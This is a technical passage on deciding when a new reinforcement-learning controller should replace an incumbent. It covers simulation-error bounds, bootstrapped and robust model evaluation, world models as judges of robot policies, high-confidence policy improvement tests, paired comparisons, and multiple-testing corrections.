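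$$|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)| \;\leq\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is 50 steps at the hotel's discount of 0.98. It multiplies the reward error once and the transition error twice, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are less serious. A wrong reward affects a single step, but a wrong transition puts the simulation in the wrong state and can distort every later reward.

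Lobel and Parr show that this bound is far too pessimistic over long horizons, because it counts the same misplaced probability again at each step. Their replacement is exact in the worst case:

$$|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)| \;\leq\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

The worst case has only two states, which in the building could be a working valve, which earns a reward of 1 at every step, and a permanently jammed valve, which earns 0. Suppose the real valve never jams, but the model gives it a 1 per cent chance of jamming at each step. The model's rewards are right, and $\epsilon_T$ is 0.02 because the probability of each of the two next states is off by 0.01. The true value is 50, but the value in the model is $1/(1-0.98\times0.99)$, or about 33.6, so a 1 per cent error in one step leads to a 33 per cent error in value.

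The model's error is larger without discounting. Over a day of 288 steps, the return is 288 for the real valve and averages 94 for the simulated one. Even if the simulated valve has only a one in a thousand chance of jamming at each step, its average return is 250, which is 13 per cent too low.

The opposite error is more dangerous for a replacement test. Suppose the candidate moves the valve so abruptly that it jams once in a thousand steps. The incumbent never moves it that way, so a model fitted to the incumbent's log contains no jams. The simulation predicts a return of 288, but the actual return in the building is 250.

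The lemma's main assumption is that the model is accurate in every state, but the evaluator can check this only for the states and actions in the log. A second version in the *Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* uses the average error on logged data instead of the worst error. It also adds a term for how far the evaluated policy diverges from the one that collected the data, so coverage matters here too.

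Systems also differ in how much they amplify errors. For continuous states, *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the prediction error after $n$ steps by

$$\Delta\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1})$$

where $\Delta$ is the one-step error and $K$ is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Heated rooms tend to be forgiving. Two rooms that start at 19 and 21 °C, with the same weather and valve setting, drift towards the same temperature. With $K=0.95$ and a one-step error of 0.02 °C, the predicted temperature is never more than 0.4 °C off. In a system that pushes nearby states apart, like a pole balanced on a cart, $K$ is above 1. At $K=1.05$, the same one-step error allows an error of about 52 units after 100 steps, so the bound says nothing useful.

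Lobel and Parr's bound is already tight, so better proofs will not remove the dependence on the horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from how engineers train the model.

### When the candidate was trained in the same model

The lemma applies to any policy, but a learner chooses its candidate by searching for a high simulated return. A policy can achieve one by controlling the building well or by exploiting situations where the model is too optimistic. For example, if the log has little data from the early morning, the fitted model may predict that a half-open valve at 4 a.m. warms the rooms with almost no energy. A good optimiser will find this error and build a heating schedule around it.

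The effect can be large even if the model makes no gross mistakes. Suppose the learner compares 100 candidates, each exactly as good as the incumbent, and the model's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the incumbent's value. On average, the candidate that looks best will appear 12.5 per cent better than the incumbent. Running a million more simulations in the same model won't correct this overestimate. A learning algorithm that adjusts thousands of neural network parameters searches far more than 100 candidates.

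Lobel and Parr prove that the best policy in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the lemma's bound. In the valve example, that allows a shortfall of 33 out of 50, and the incumbent may well be closer to the best than that. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) prove a similar bound in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* and stress that it does not make the policy safe to deploy. In their tests on a grid problem that imitates customers moving through a website, the best policy in a model built from few samples could be much worse than the baseline.

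Fitting a second model to days that the learner never used removes the bias in favor of the new controller that came from chance events in the first set of days, because the new days have different ones. It doesn't remove errors that both models share, for example if both use the same wrong class of functions or neither has data from four in the morning.

A safer arrangement is to use the model only to propose candidates. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) train their agent on trajectories predicted by an ensemble of neural networks, where a crash does no damage. The new policy then replaces the old one only if it passes a test on reward and meets limits on costs, both checked by high-confidence importance sampling on real data. If the model is poor, the agent wastes time on candidates that fail, but the model's errors never enter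 the test. However, the test needs importance weights, and avoiding them is the main advantage of using a model as the judge.

### Bootstrapped models

If a learned model has to be used to evaluate the candidate, its estimate needs a margin for error. Hanna and colleagues get one by bootstrapping, which means resampling the log to estimate how much the result would vary with different data. From a log of $n$ episodes, their program draws $n$ at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It fits a model to the resampled log, simulates the candidate in that model and records the average return. It does this 2,000 times and sorts the results. For an error level of 0.05, the lower bound is the 100th lowest estimate.

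They tested this on Mountain Car and on CliffWorld, in which a moving point has to steer between cliffs, and used a million live runs to find each candidate's true value. When the model class was suitable, the bounds came close to the true value with much less data than importance sampling needed. They exceeded the true value no more than about 5 per cent of the time, the permitted rate, except when the log was tiny.

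The bootstrap accounts for sampling error, but only approximately, because its guarantee holds in the limit of large logs. Hanna and colleagues call such bounds "semi-safe". The bootstrap does not account for a wrong model class. All 2,000 models belong to the same class, so if that class is wrong, their estimates converge on the same wrong value as data increases. Hanna and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting CliffWorld's linear dynamics with polynomial terms but leaving out the linear one. The bound quickly settled too low. The error happened to be on the safe side; an error in the other direction would have made the test accept bad controllers with growing confidence.

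They also derive a bound on the bias itself. For episodes of $L$ steps with rewards up to $r_{\max}$,

$$|\hat V(\pi_e)-V(\pi_e)| \;\leq\; 2\sqrt2\,L\,r_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon_0+\sum_{t=1}^{L-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\rho_{1:t}\,\epsilon(s_t,a_t)\right]}$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon(s,a)$ are the model's errors on the starting state and on each transition, measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. The importance weights $\rho_{1:t}$ appear again because the model has to be accurate where the candidate goes. For a day of 288 steps and rewards up to 1, a divergence of just 0.0001 on every transition gives a bound of 138, almost half the largest possible return. Subtracting that from the estimate would make the test reject nearly every candidate. Hanna and colleagues suggest using the formula as a warning instead. They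 propose measuring the model's error on held-out episodes, weighting it towards the candidate's actions, and choosing another method if the error is large.

Hanna and colleagues also use the weighted doubly robust estimator inside the same bootstrap, so the bias from a wrong model class disappears as the log grows. With few episodes, the weighted estimates are still biased towards the incumbent's value. Hanna and colleagues consider this harmless when the incumbent is the baseline, because the bias cannot by itself make a worse candidate appear better than the incumbent, although it does narrow the gap between them.

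### The worst case over plausible models

A stricter approach keeps every model that the data cannot rule out. Petrik and colleagues count how often each action occurred in each state, $N(s,a)$, and calculate a radius

$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\ln\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}}$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true next-state probabilities lie within this distance of the observed frequencies for every state and action at once. The set of plausible models contains everything inside these radii. The candidate's value under the least favourable model in the set is therefore a lower confidence bound on its true value, and it holds for a finite log. (The online algorithm CUCBVI uses the same worst-case calculation while it explores.)

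Making the set small takes a lot of data. For 50 states, 5 actions and $\delta=0.05$, a radius of 0.1 requires about 8,600 examples of every action in every state, or 2.2 million in total. A building that records 288 steps a day would need over 20 years to collect them, even if it tried all actions equally often. A radius of 0.02, the error in the valve example, would take 25 times as long. Daoudi and colleagues add that one can build a provably good model only in restricted cases, such as systems whose states fit in a small table.

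This bound covers more than the bootstrap. Where the incumbent rarely tried an action, the radius is large, so the worst case includes the action being harmful. But the bound assumes that the list of states is complete. If the table leaves out the outdoor temperature, for example, the counts understate how much heat an open valve delivers, because the incumbent opens the valve widest on cold days, when the rooms warm slowly. With more data, the radius shrinks around this wrong figure. An engineer who suspects such an error can set a wider radius by hand, and the bound then holds as long as the true system lies within it.

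The standard way to compare the two controllers is to adopt the candidate if its worst value over the set of plausible models exceeds the incumbent's best. Petrik and colleagues give an example where this test fails badly. One part of the system is uncertain and affects both controllers equally, while the candidate does slightly better in a part that the model describes exactly. In one plausible model the candidate scores 11 and the incumbent 10. In another they score −9 and −10. The candidate is better by 1 in both models, but the test compares −9 with 10 and rejects it. If the set is wide enough, the test can reject even an exact copy of the incumbent.

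Their alternative, robust baseline regret, evaluates both policies in the same model before looking for the worst case. Writing $V_M$ for value in model $M$, $\mathcal M$ for the plausible set and $\pi_0$ for the baseline, it selects the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{M\in\mathcal M}\;\left[V_M(\pi)-V_M(\pi_0)\right]$$

In the example this gives the correct gain of 1. The baseline always scores zero, so the method never has to choose a policy with a negative guarantee. It can also change the controller where the model is accurate and keep the old behaviour elsewhere. Sometimes the best policy is random. In one of the paper's examples, choosing between two actions with equal probability guarantees a gain of 0.5, while always choosing either one guarantees no gain.

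Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A practical version makes the problem tractable by treating the model as exact for the actions the baseline would choose and keeping the uncertainty for all others. The log usually comes from the baseline, so it contains the most data on those actions, but the guarantee still depends on how accurate the model is for them.

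Petrik and colleagues tested this version on battery trading, where the controller buys and sells electricity as prices move. The physics of charging is well understood, so the model's only uncertainty was in the transitions among 10 price levels, rather than in all 1,000 combinations of state and action. The approximate method performed best in most cases, though they averaged the results over only five runs.

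### When shared errors cancel

Robust baseline regret works because an error that affects both controllers equally cancels out of the difference between them. If the model overstates all energy use by 8 per cent, an incumbent that uses 100 kWh appears to use 108, and a candidate that uses 90 appears to use 97.2. The estimated saving is 10.8 kWh, which is only 0.8 above the true saving, although the individual estimates are off by 8 and 7.2. Comparing the candidate's simulated 97.2 with the incumbent's measured 100 would show a saving of only 2.8 kWh. The evaluator should therefore simulate both controllers, even though the log already records how the incumbent performed.

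The model's errors don't cancel when they affect only one controller. If the model is wrong about heating at four in the morning and the incumbent never heats then, the whole error falls on the candidate. The simulated incumbent may still match its log perfectly and give the operator false confidence in the model. Training the candidate in the model makes this problem more likely, because it steers the candidate toward situations where the error makes it look better. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, a judge whose estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value for every policy can still be off by $2\epsilon$ when estimating the difference between two policies.

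Errors also don't cancel if the system reacts to the new controller. Wang and colleagues simulated card games and other settings in which the other players adapted to each new policy. In 51 of 90 cases, none of the policies rated best by a judge that needs little computation was among the best after deployment.

Simulating both controllers with the same weather and random events saves computing time but has no effect on model bias. If the two simulated returns have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their difference is a tenth of what it would be with independent runs, so fewer runs are needed to compare the controllers.

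### Learned simulators against real trials

Robotics now provides the largest test of models as judges. The models are video generators, usually called world models, that predict what a robot's cameras would see after each action. The policy receives the predicted images and chooses its next action. Another program, or a person, then checks the video to determine whether the robot completed its task. Real trials are slow, and *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 100 hours of human work for one evaluation of 2,500 trials.

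Many of the reported rankings are good. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in its model and closely reproduced their order on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. This took the equivalent of 100 hours on a single high-end processor, and the agreement improved as the number of simulated trials grew. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies from the same leaderboard on 90 matched real sessions each, and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. However, its model received the policy's action sequence along with the first image, so the policies did not have to react to the model's predictions. This is easier than simulating an untried controller, whose actions depend on what it sees.

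Other results are less reassuring. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three robot policies in five world models. In one setting, some of the models ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on the real robot. *BWM* (2026) lists correlations from 0.483 to 0.986 for six world models on the same five policies, although the reference was a conventional physics simulator, not a real robot. So the general approach can work, but an operator still has to establish that a particular model works.

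A model can also rank policies well but give them the wrong scores. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that simulated and real scores correlated strongly on four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly higher. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier than they were in reality, though the study tested only three policies, with five real trials per task for each. *DreamTrue* (2026) identified one cause by comparing world models with a physics simulator. When the robot failed to grasp an object, the standard models often generated a video in which it completed the task anyway. The line fitted to the standard models' results gives a policy with a true success rate of 10 per cent a predicted rate of about 18 per cent. That policy would appear to beat an incumbent with a measured rate of 15 per cent. If the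 evaluator simulated the incumbent too, the incumbent's predicted rate would be about 22 per cent, and the new policy would fail the comparison.

Running both controllers in the learned model does not always show which is better. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies, again checking the results against a conventional simulator. Its own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. A publicly available video model, adapted to the same tasks, had a rank correlation of 0.90 but underrated the strongest policies. It put three policies with true success rates of 79, 82 and 85 per cent at about 67, 69 and 67 per cent, with the best of the three marginally lowest. A learning system relying on this model would have refused to replace the 82 per cent policy with the 85 per cent one.

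Ma and colleagues used 324,000 simulated segments, paired with real robot runs, to find which properties make a world model a good judge. Realism in short clips was a poor guide. Several general video generators began plausibly, but small errors fed into each new prediction, and within 40 seconds the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity. On some standard quality measures, worse judges even tended to score higher. The score for keeping the background stable had a correlation of −0.45 with a model's quality as a judge, because a model that ignores the robot's actions and produces a still image scores very well on it.

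These comparisons mostly use policies of clearly different ability, while successive candidates in a learning system may differ by only a few per cent. Wang and colleagues prove that accuracy over a whole range of policies does not guarantee accuracy on such close pairs. For example, a judge might correctly score 100 policies with values evenly spaced from 0 to 1, except for two neighbours whose values it swaps. Its average error would be 0.0002 and its rank correlation above 0.9999, but it would wrongly approve every proposal to replace the better of those two with the worse. Training a learner inside the judge's own model pushes the learner towards such pairs, because the model's errors raise the learner's score there.

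## How much evidence is enough to replace the incumbent?

In the two-action example, importance sampling estimates the candidate's value at 0.68 on average, and the incumbent's value is 0.54. With 1,000 logged decisions, the estimate has a standard error of 0.049, so a gap of 0.14 is unlikely to be due to luck. With 100 decisions, the standard error is 0.154, which is larger than the gap, and a candidate no better than the incumbent would often score just as well. The operator therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how large a gap to require for a given amount of data.

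High-confidence policy improvement, the 2015 method of Thomas and colleagues, adopts a new controller only when off-policy evaluation shows that it beats the one in use. Researchers still build on this method or compare newer ones with it.

### One test from start to finish

Before looking at the data, the operator chooses the baseline and the error level $\delta$. The software rescales all returns to lie between 0 and 1 and divides the logged episodes into a training set and a test set. Thomas and colleagues put a fifth of the episodes in the training set and the rest in the test set. A learner then uses the training set to find a single candidate. For each episode in the test set, the evaluator multiplies the return by the importance weight,

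$$X_i = w(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i)$$

and from these numbers it computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value. If the bound is at least as high as the baseline, the candidate replaces the incumbent. Otherwise the program returns "no solution found" and the incumbent stays.

Thomas and colleagues also wrote a search that chooses which candidate policy to test. It uses the training data to predict the lower bound each policy would get on a test set of the known size. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated value. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

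In the two-action example, suppose the training data are accurate, the baseline is 0.54 and $\delta$ is 0.05. With 1,000 test decisions, the search selects the policy that always picks B, which has a value of 0.70 and a predicted bound of 0.61. With 200, no policy has a predicted bound above 0.54. The search then selects a policy that picks B a little under 60 per cent of the time. Its predicted bound is 0.505, so it will probably fail the test.

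When the training set is small, the search tends to overfit, finding a policy that seems certain to pass but fails on the test set. Thomas and colleagues reduce this by restricting the search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. If the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and the mixing weight is 0.5, the candidate's probability for that action must lie between 0.2 and 0.7. They choose the mixing weight by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on one part of the training set and checking the result on another.

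### Why choosing and testing need different data

Thomas and colleagues use an example with two policies to explain the problem. Suppose the program tests both on the same data and returns either one that passes. Each test can wrongly pass a bad policy with probability $\delta$, so the chance of returning a bad policy can be as high as $2\delta$.

The chance of wrongly accepting at least one candidate grows quickly with the number tested. If 20 candidates are each exactly as good as the baseline and their estimates are independent, the chance that at least one passes at an error level of 5 per cent is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. The highest estimate also tends to be too high, for the same reason as when a candidate is chosen by its simulated return. With the standard error of 0.049 from the example, it would overstate that candidate's performance by 0.09 on average.

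With separate data, the learner chooses its candidate before the evaluator uses the test set. Lucky episodes in the training set may lead the learner to choose the wrong policy, but they don't inflate that policy's estimated performance on the test set. The chance of a wrong replacement therefore stays at or below $\delta$, however many policies the learner considered. Setting aside a fifth of the log for training makes the margin of error about 12 per cent wider than it would be if the whole log were used for testing.

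This protection holds for only one test. If an engineer adjusts a rejected candidate and retests it on the same episodes, those episodes have become training data.

### Three lower bounds

Thomas and colleagues compare three methods of computing the bound. The methods differ in what they assume about the weighted returns $X_i$, which usually include many small values and a few very large ones.

The most cautious uses a concentration inequality, a mathematical limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. The evaluator first caps each weighted return at a number $c$, so that $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$. The bound is

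$$\bar Y \;-\; s_Y\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \;-\; \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where $\bar Y$ and $s_Y$ are the mean and standard deviation of the capped values and $n$ is their number. The second term allows for the spread in the log. The last allows for rare large values that the log may have missed, and it grows with the cap. A low cap makes this term smaller but also lowers the mean, so the program finds a good compromise on a twentieth of the test data and computes the bound on the rest. The bound requires independent episodes and weighted returns that are never negative. It then holds for a log of any size, whatever the distribution.

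In the two-action example, no weighted return exceeds 4.5, so capping isn't necessary. With 1,000 decisions, the average bound is about 0.68 − 0.132 − 0.039 = 0.509. This is below the incumbent's value of 0.54, so the test would usually reject the candidate even though it is better by 0.14. The average bound reaches 0.54 only at about 1,400 decisions, not counting the twentieth of the data used to choose the cap.

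Student's t-test gives a tighter bound:

$$\bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s_X}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $t_{1-\delta,n-1}$ comes from a standard table and is about 1.65 when $\delta=0.05$ and the log is large. In the example, the average bound at 1,000 decisions is 0.60. The formula assumes that the mean of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution. This assumption becomes accurate as the log grows, but how large the log must be depends on how uneven the weights are.

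When the rare extreme values are positive, the error usually makes the lower bound too low, which is safe. A log with several of these values has a high mean, but also a high standard deviation, which lowers the bound. A log without them has a mean that is too low. This protection disappears when returns are negative. Suppose one episode in a hundred combines a large weight with a large loss, and all the others have a weighted return of zero. A log of 100 episodes has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such loss. Its mean and standard deviation are then both zero, so the computed lower bound is zero, which is above the true value.

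The third method is the bootstrap again, this time without a model: the program resamples the weighted returns and records their mean. A plain bootstrap would take the 5th percentile of these means, but Thomas and colleagues use a corrected version known as BCa, for "bias corrected and accelerated". It takes the percentile

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+z_\delta}{1-a(z_0+z_\delta)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_\delta$ is −1.645 for $\delta=0.05$. The number $z_0$ depends on the share of resampled means that fall below the log's own mean, and $a$ measures how lopsided the data are. With both at zero, the formula gives the 5th percentile. In the two-action example with 50 decisions, each is about 0.05, and the formula gives roughly the 8th, so the bound is higher and easier to pass.

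The BCa bootstrap doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it can only recombine episodes in the log. In the example of the rare large loss, every resample of a log without losses also has a mean of zero, so BCa makes the same mistake as the t-test. Thomas and colleagues class their method as safe with the concentration inequality and as semi-safe with the t-test or BCa, which each rely on an assumption that is reasonable but not strictly true.

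They tested all three on simulated data from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail like that of weighted returns. They ran 100,000 trials for each log size from 20 to 2,000 and counted how often the bound exceeded the true mean.

| Method | Assumption about the weighted returns | Average bound in the two-action example, 1,000 decisions | Error rate in the gamma trials (5% allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
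| Concentration inequality | independent and never negative | 0.51 | zero |
| Student's t | their mean is normally distributed | 0.60 | lower at first, approaching 5% |
| BCa bootstrap | the log resembles the full distribution | 0.60 | about 5% throughout |

The gamma data are a mild test, though. Their skewness, a standard measure of lopsidedness, is 1.4, compared with 2.1 for the weighted returns in the one-decision example and about 3,000 for the weights in the ten-decision version. Good performance on the gamma data is therefore weak evidence of good performance on long episodes.

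### The 2015 experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task, giving it a single batch of trajectories and averaging the results over 100 trials. With 50 trajectories, the version using the concentration inequality never changed the policy. It produced improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when cross-validation was used to restrict the search. The t-test version needed less data, and the BCa version needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions moved to an optimal policy in one step.

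They also ran an incremental version, which repeats the test as data arrive. With BCa, it found improvements after as few as 50 trajectories. On Mountain Car, every version of it wrongly accepted less than 0.6 per cent of policies, although they had allowed 5 per cent. It made no errors on a small grid problem.

An error rate can be low because the test is strict or because the learner proposes few bad policies. The initial policy on the grid left room for improvement, and the search looked for policies that would do well. Many candidates were therefore probably better than the baseline, and accepting one of those cannot be an error. The results show that the whole system rarely adopted a worse policy in these tasks, but they are weaker evidence of how well the semi-safe bounds would reject bad candidates if the learner proposed them often.

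The third task used data from one of the 20 largest companies in the United States by revenue. The policy chose which advertisement to show each visitor to a web page, and Thomas and colleagues scored the learned policies on 20,000 simulated episodes. They again found no errors, and concluded that a realistic amount of data was enough for improvements at 95 per cent confidence. But they ran only ten trials, and even if each had a 25 per cent chance of an error, all ten would be error-free about 6 per cent of the time.

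### What must the candidate beat?

In these experiments, the baseline was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, but the test treated it as exact. If that estimate is too low, a candidate can truly beat it and still be worse than the incumbent. For example, if the incumbent's true value is 0.54, an estimate from 100 decisions has a standard error of 0.05. About one time in six, the estimate will be below 0.49, and a candidate with a true value of 0.50 would then count as an improvement.

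The two-action example shows how much the choice of baseline affects the data required. Assume that the estimates follow a normal distribution and that the error level is 5 per cent, so the margin is 1.645 standard errors. The average lower bound clears the baseline when the gap between the two values equals this margin. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance contributed by each decision, the number of decisions required is

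$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{0.14}\right)^2$$

Suppose first that years of operation have established the incumbent's value of 0.54 almost exactly. The only uncertainty is then in the candidate's estimate. A successful A has a weighted return of 0.125 and makes up 40 per cent of the log, while a successful B has a weighted return of 4.5 and makes up 14 per cent. Failures count as zero. The variance is

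$$0.4\times0.125^2+0.14\times4.5^2-0.68^2=2.379$$

and the average bound clears the baseline at 329 decisions.

If the operator instead has to measure the incumbent on a separate, equally large set of decisions, the variance of the incumbent's returns, 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248, brings the total variance to 2.627. The average bound then clears at 363 decisions for the candidate's estimate, plus another 363 for the incumbent's.

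A paired comparison uses the same decisions for both. The log already records the incumbent's return $R_i$, so the evaluator can subtract it from the candidate's weighted return and test whether the average difference is above zero:

$$D_i = w_iR_i-R_i=(w_i-1)R_i$$

The difference is −0.875 for a successful A, 3.5 for a successful B and zero for any failure. Its variance is

$$0.4\times0.875^2+0.14\times3.5^2-0.14^2=2.002$$

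which brings the number down to 277. The paired test needs less data than the test against a known baseline because part of the luck in the log cancels out. A run of easy cases raises both estimates.

With 277 decisions, the bound is as likely to fall below zero as above it, so this candidate fails half the time even though it is better than the incumbent. For a 95 per cent chance of passing, the true gap has to be twice the margin. Halving the margin would achieve this, but it takes four times as much data.

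Pairing helps much more when the candidate is close to the incumbent. The last column of the table shows the number of decisions for a candidate that picks B 25 per cent of the time instead of 90 per cent. Its value is 0.55, so the gap between it and the incumbent is only 0.01.

| How the operator knows the baseline | Variance per decision | Passes half the time | Passes 95% of the time | Small step: passes half the time |
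|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 2.379 | 329 | 1,314 | 7,246 |
| Estimated from as many separate decisions | 2.627 | 363 | 1,451 | 13,967 |
| Paired on the same decisions | 2.002 | 277 | 1,106 | 277 |

For the small step, the gap and every difference $D_i$ shrink by a factor of fourteen, so their ratio doesn't change. The other two tests have to detect a gap of 0.01 against the full variation in the outcomes.

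Some operators may prefer to require the candidate's lower bound to exceed the incumbent's upper bound. If each bound gets half of the 5 per cent error level, the original candidate needs 817 decisions to have a 50 per cent chance of passing, almost three times as many as with the paired test.

This simple form of pairing works when the incumbent is the baseline and also produced the log. If the baseline is an older policy, such as the building's original formula, the evaluator has to reweight the log for both the candidate and the older policy and test the difference $(w_i-w_i^0)R_i$, where $w_i^0$ is the older policy's importance weight.

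### A bound on one side and an estimate on the other

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, applied high-confidence policy improvement to simulated cars. Their system collects 39 trajectories per round, a third for training and two thirds for testing. It trains a candidate policy with PPO, a learning algorithm that limits the size of each policy update. The candidate replaces the current policy if the BCa lower bound on its return, at 90 per cent confidence by default, exceeds the current policy's average return on the same test data. Otherwise, the car keeps its current policy and the system adds the next 39 trajectories to the log.

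In two emergencies, a truck cutting in and a car braking hard ahead, the system's final returns were 44.7 and 108.2 per cent higher than those of PPO without the test. Hu and colleagues also compared confidence levels of 70, 80 and 90 per cent, and found that stricter levels led to fewer replacements and steadier progress. They judged the method by its learning curves and final returns, not by how often an accepted policy was worse than its predecessor, so we can't tell from the results whether the error rate stayed within 10 per cent.

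There is reason to doubt that it always would. The rule allows for uncertainty in the candidate's estimate but treats the incumbent's as exact. What this does depends on how the two estimates move together. Under the incumbent, the covariance between the weighted return $wR$ and the plain return $R$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[wR^2]-V(\pi_e)V(\pi_b)$. The weight turns the first term into the average of $R^2$ under the candidate, so for two policies of equal value the covariance is simply the variance of the candidate's own returns. The variance of the difference is therefore

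$$\mathrm{Var}(wR-R)=\mathrm{Var}(wR)+\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_b}(R)-2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_e}(R)$$

The rule uses only the first term, which makes it too strict if the candidate's returns vary at least about as much as the incumbent's. For the small-step candidate in the table, for example, such a rule at the 5 per cent level would need 7,246 decisions, while the paired test needs 277.

The rule becomes too lenient if the variance of the candidate's returns is less than half the variance of the incumbent's. Suppose action A always returns 0.5, while B returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The incumbent picks each action half the time, and the candidate picks A 90 per cent of the time. Both policies have a value of 0.5, but the candidate's returns vary less. The variance of its weighted return is 0.165, and the variance of the difference is 0.24. At 90 per cent confidence, the rule would adopt this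 candidate about 14 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, and would adopt a very slightly worse one almost as often.

The scale of the returns creates a larger risk. Hu and colleagues rescale them to lie between −1 and 1, while Thomas and colleagues use 0 to 1. Over a long drive, nearly all the importance weights can be close to zero, as in the ten-decision example, which makes the weighted returns close to zero too. On a scale from 0 to 1, this puts the candidate near the bottom, so it fails. On a scale from −1 to 1, zero is the midpoint. If the incumbent's average return is −0.3, a candidate could pass with a lower bound near zero even though the log contains almost no information about it.

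### Testing several candidates on one log

An operator may want to test both a bold candidate and a cautious one, and adopt the bold one if the evidence allows it. The simplest way to test $k$ candidates is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each test an error level of $\delta/k$. This keeps the total chance of a mistake within $\delta$, regardless of how the estimates depend on each other. With five candidates and a total error level of 5 per cent, the margin grows from 1.645 to 2.326 standard errors. In the two-action example, the paired test would then need 553 decisions instead of 277 to pass half the time.

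*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction for choices between two treatments. The learner may abstain, or decline to choose, for some people. When it abstains in training, it receives the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus. With a bonus of 0.05, it does better to abstain wherever the treatments' outcomes differ by less than 0.10. To identify these cases, the learner takes the policy with the highest estimated value, collects others that score almost as well, and abstains where they disagree with it. It then uses the baseline's choice in those cases.

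The experiments used five bonuses from 0 to 0.20, which give up to five candidates. A larger bonus leaves more decisions to the baseline. The program tests the candidates in order, starting with the smallest bonus, and adopts the first whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero. The test is paired, so the difference is exactly zero for people who get the same decision from the candidate and the baseline, and their outcomes add no noise.

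Sawarni and colleagues compared their method on synthetic data with two versions of the 2015 method and with a simpler approach that tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, their method's error rate was at or below the allowed 5 per cent. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements most often and had the largest average gain among accepted policies. With 500 or fewer, the simpler approach did better. One likely reason is that the simpler approach tests a single candidate at the full 5 per cent error level, so it needs no correction for testing several.

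Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when candidates resemble each other, because their estimates then tend to be wrong together. Schweisthal and colleagues take advantage of this in choosing how many responses a language model should generate before a scoring program picks one. The candidates are different values of $N$, and the baseline is $N=1$, the model's ordinary behaviour. For each prompt $i$, the evaluator computes the doubly robust estimate for $N$ responses minus the one for a single response. It averages these differences over the $n$ prompts to get $\hat\Delta_N$, with standard deviation $\hat\tau_N$. The lower bound on the improvement is

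$$\hat\Delta_N-c\,\frac{\hat\tau_N}{\sqrt n}$$

with the same $c$ for every $N$.

To find $c$, the program multiplies each prompt's deviation from the average by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. It uses the same random numbers for all candidates, which preserves any correlation between their estimates. It then sums the products for each candidate, divides each sum by that candidate's standard error and records the largest result. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these largest results becomes $c$. For five candidates, $c$ would be 1.645 if their estimates were perfectly correlated and about 2.32 if they were independent. The program picks the $N$ with the highest lower bound, or $N=1$ if no bound is above zero.

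Because the bounds hold for all candidates at once, the program can choose a candidate and test it on the same prompts. But the list of candidates must still be fixed beforehand, and the scoring program and the fitted reward function must come from other data. The chance of choosing an $N$ that is worse than the baseline is guaranteed to be at most 5 per cent only in the limit of many prompts.

In Schweisthal and colleagues' synthetic tests, estimates of the policy's value became much less precise as $N$ grew. At $N=8$, the doubly robust estimator's 95 per cent intervals were 0.052 wide and contained the true value 94.7 per cent of the time. At $N=256$, they were 0.455 wide, with almost the same coverage. An estimator that relied on the fitted reward function alone gave intervals only 0.004 wide at $N=256$, but they never contained the true value because they did not account for the function's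 error, which was far larger. On mathematics problems with a real language model and a misleading scoring program, the rule based on lower bounds made fewer harmful choices than one that took the highest estimate.

### Knowing that a better policy exists

When a candidate is rejected, the operator can't tell whether the incumbent is hard to beat or the log is too small. In *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026) compare how much data it takes to find the best policy, to find a better one, and to establish only that a better one exists. They consider $k$ types of people, two treatments, and $n$ observations of each treatment on each type. In their setting, a policy is better if it beats both giving everyone the first treatment and giving everyone the second.
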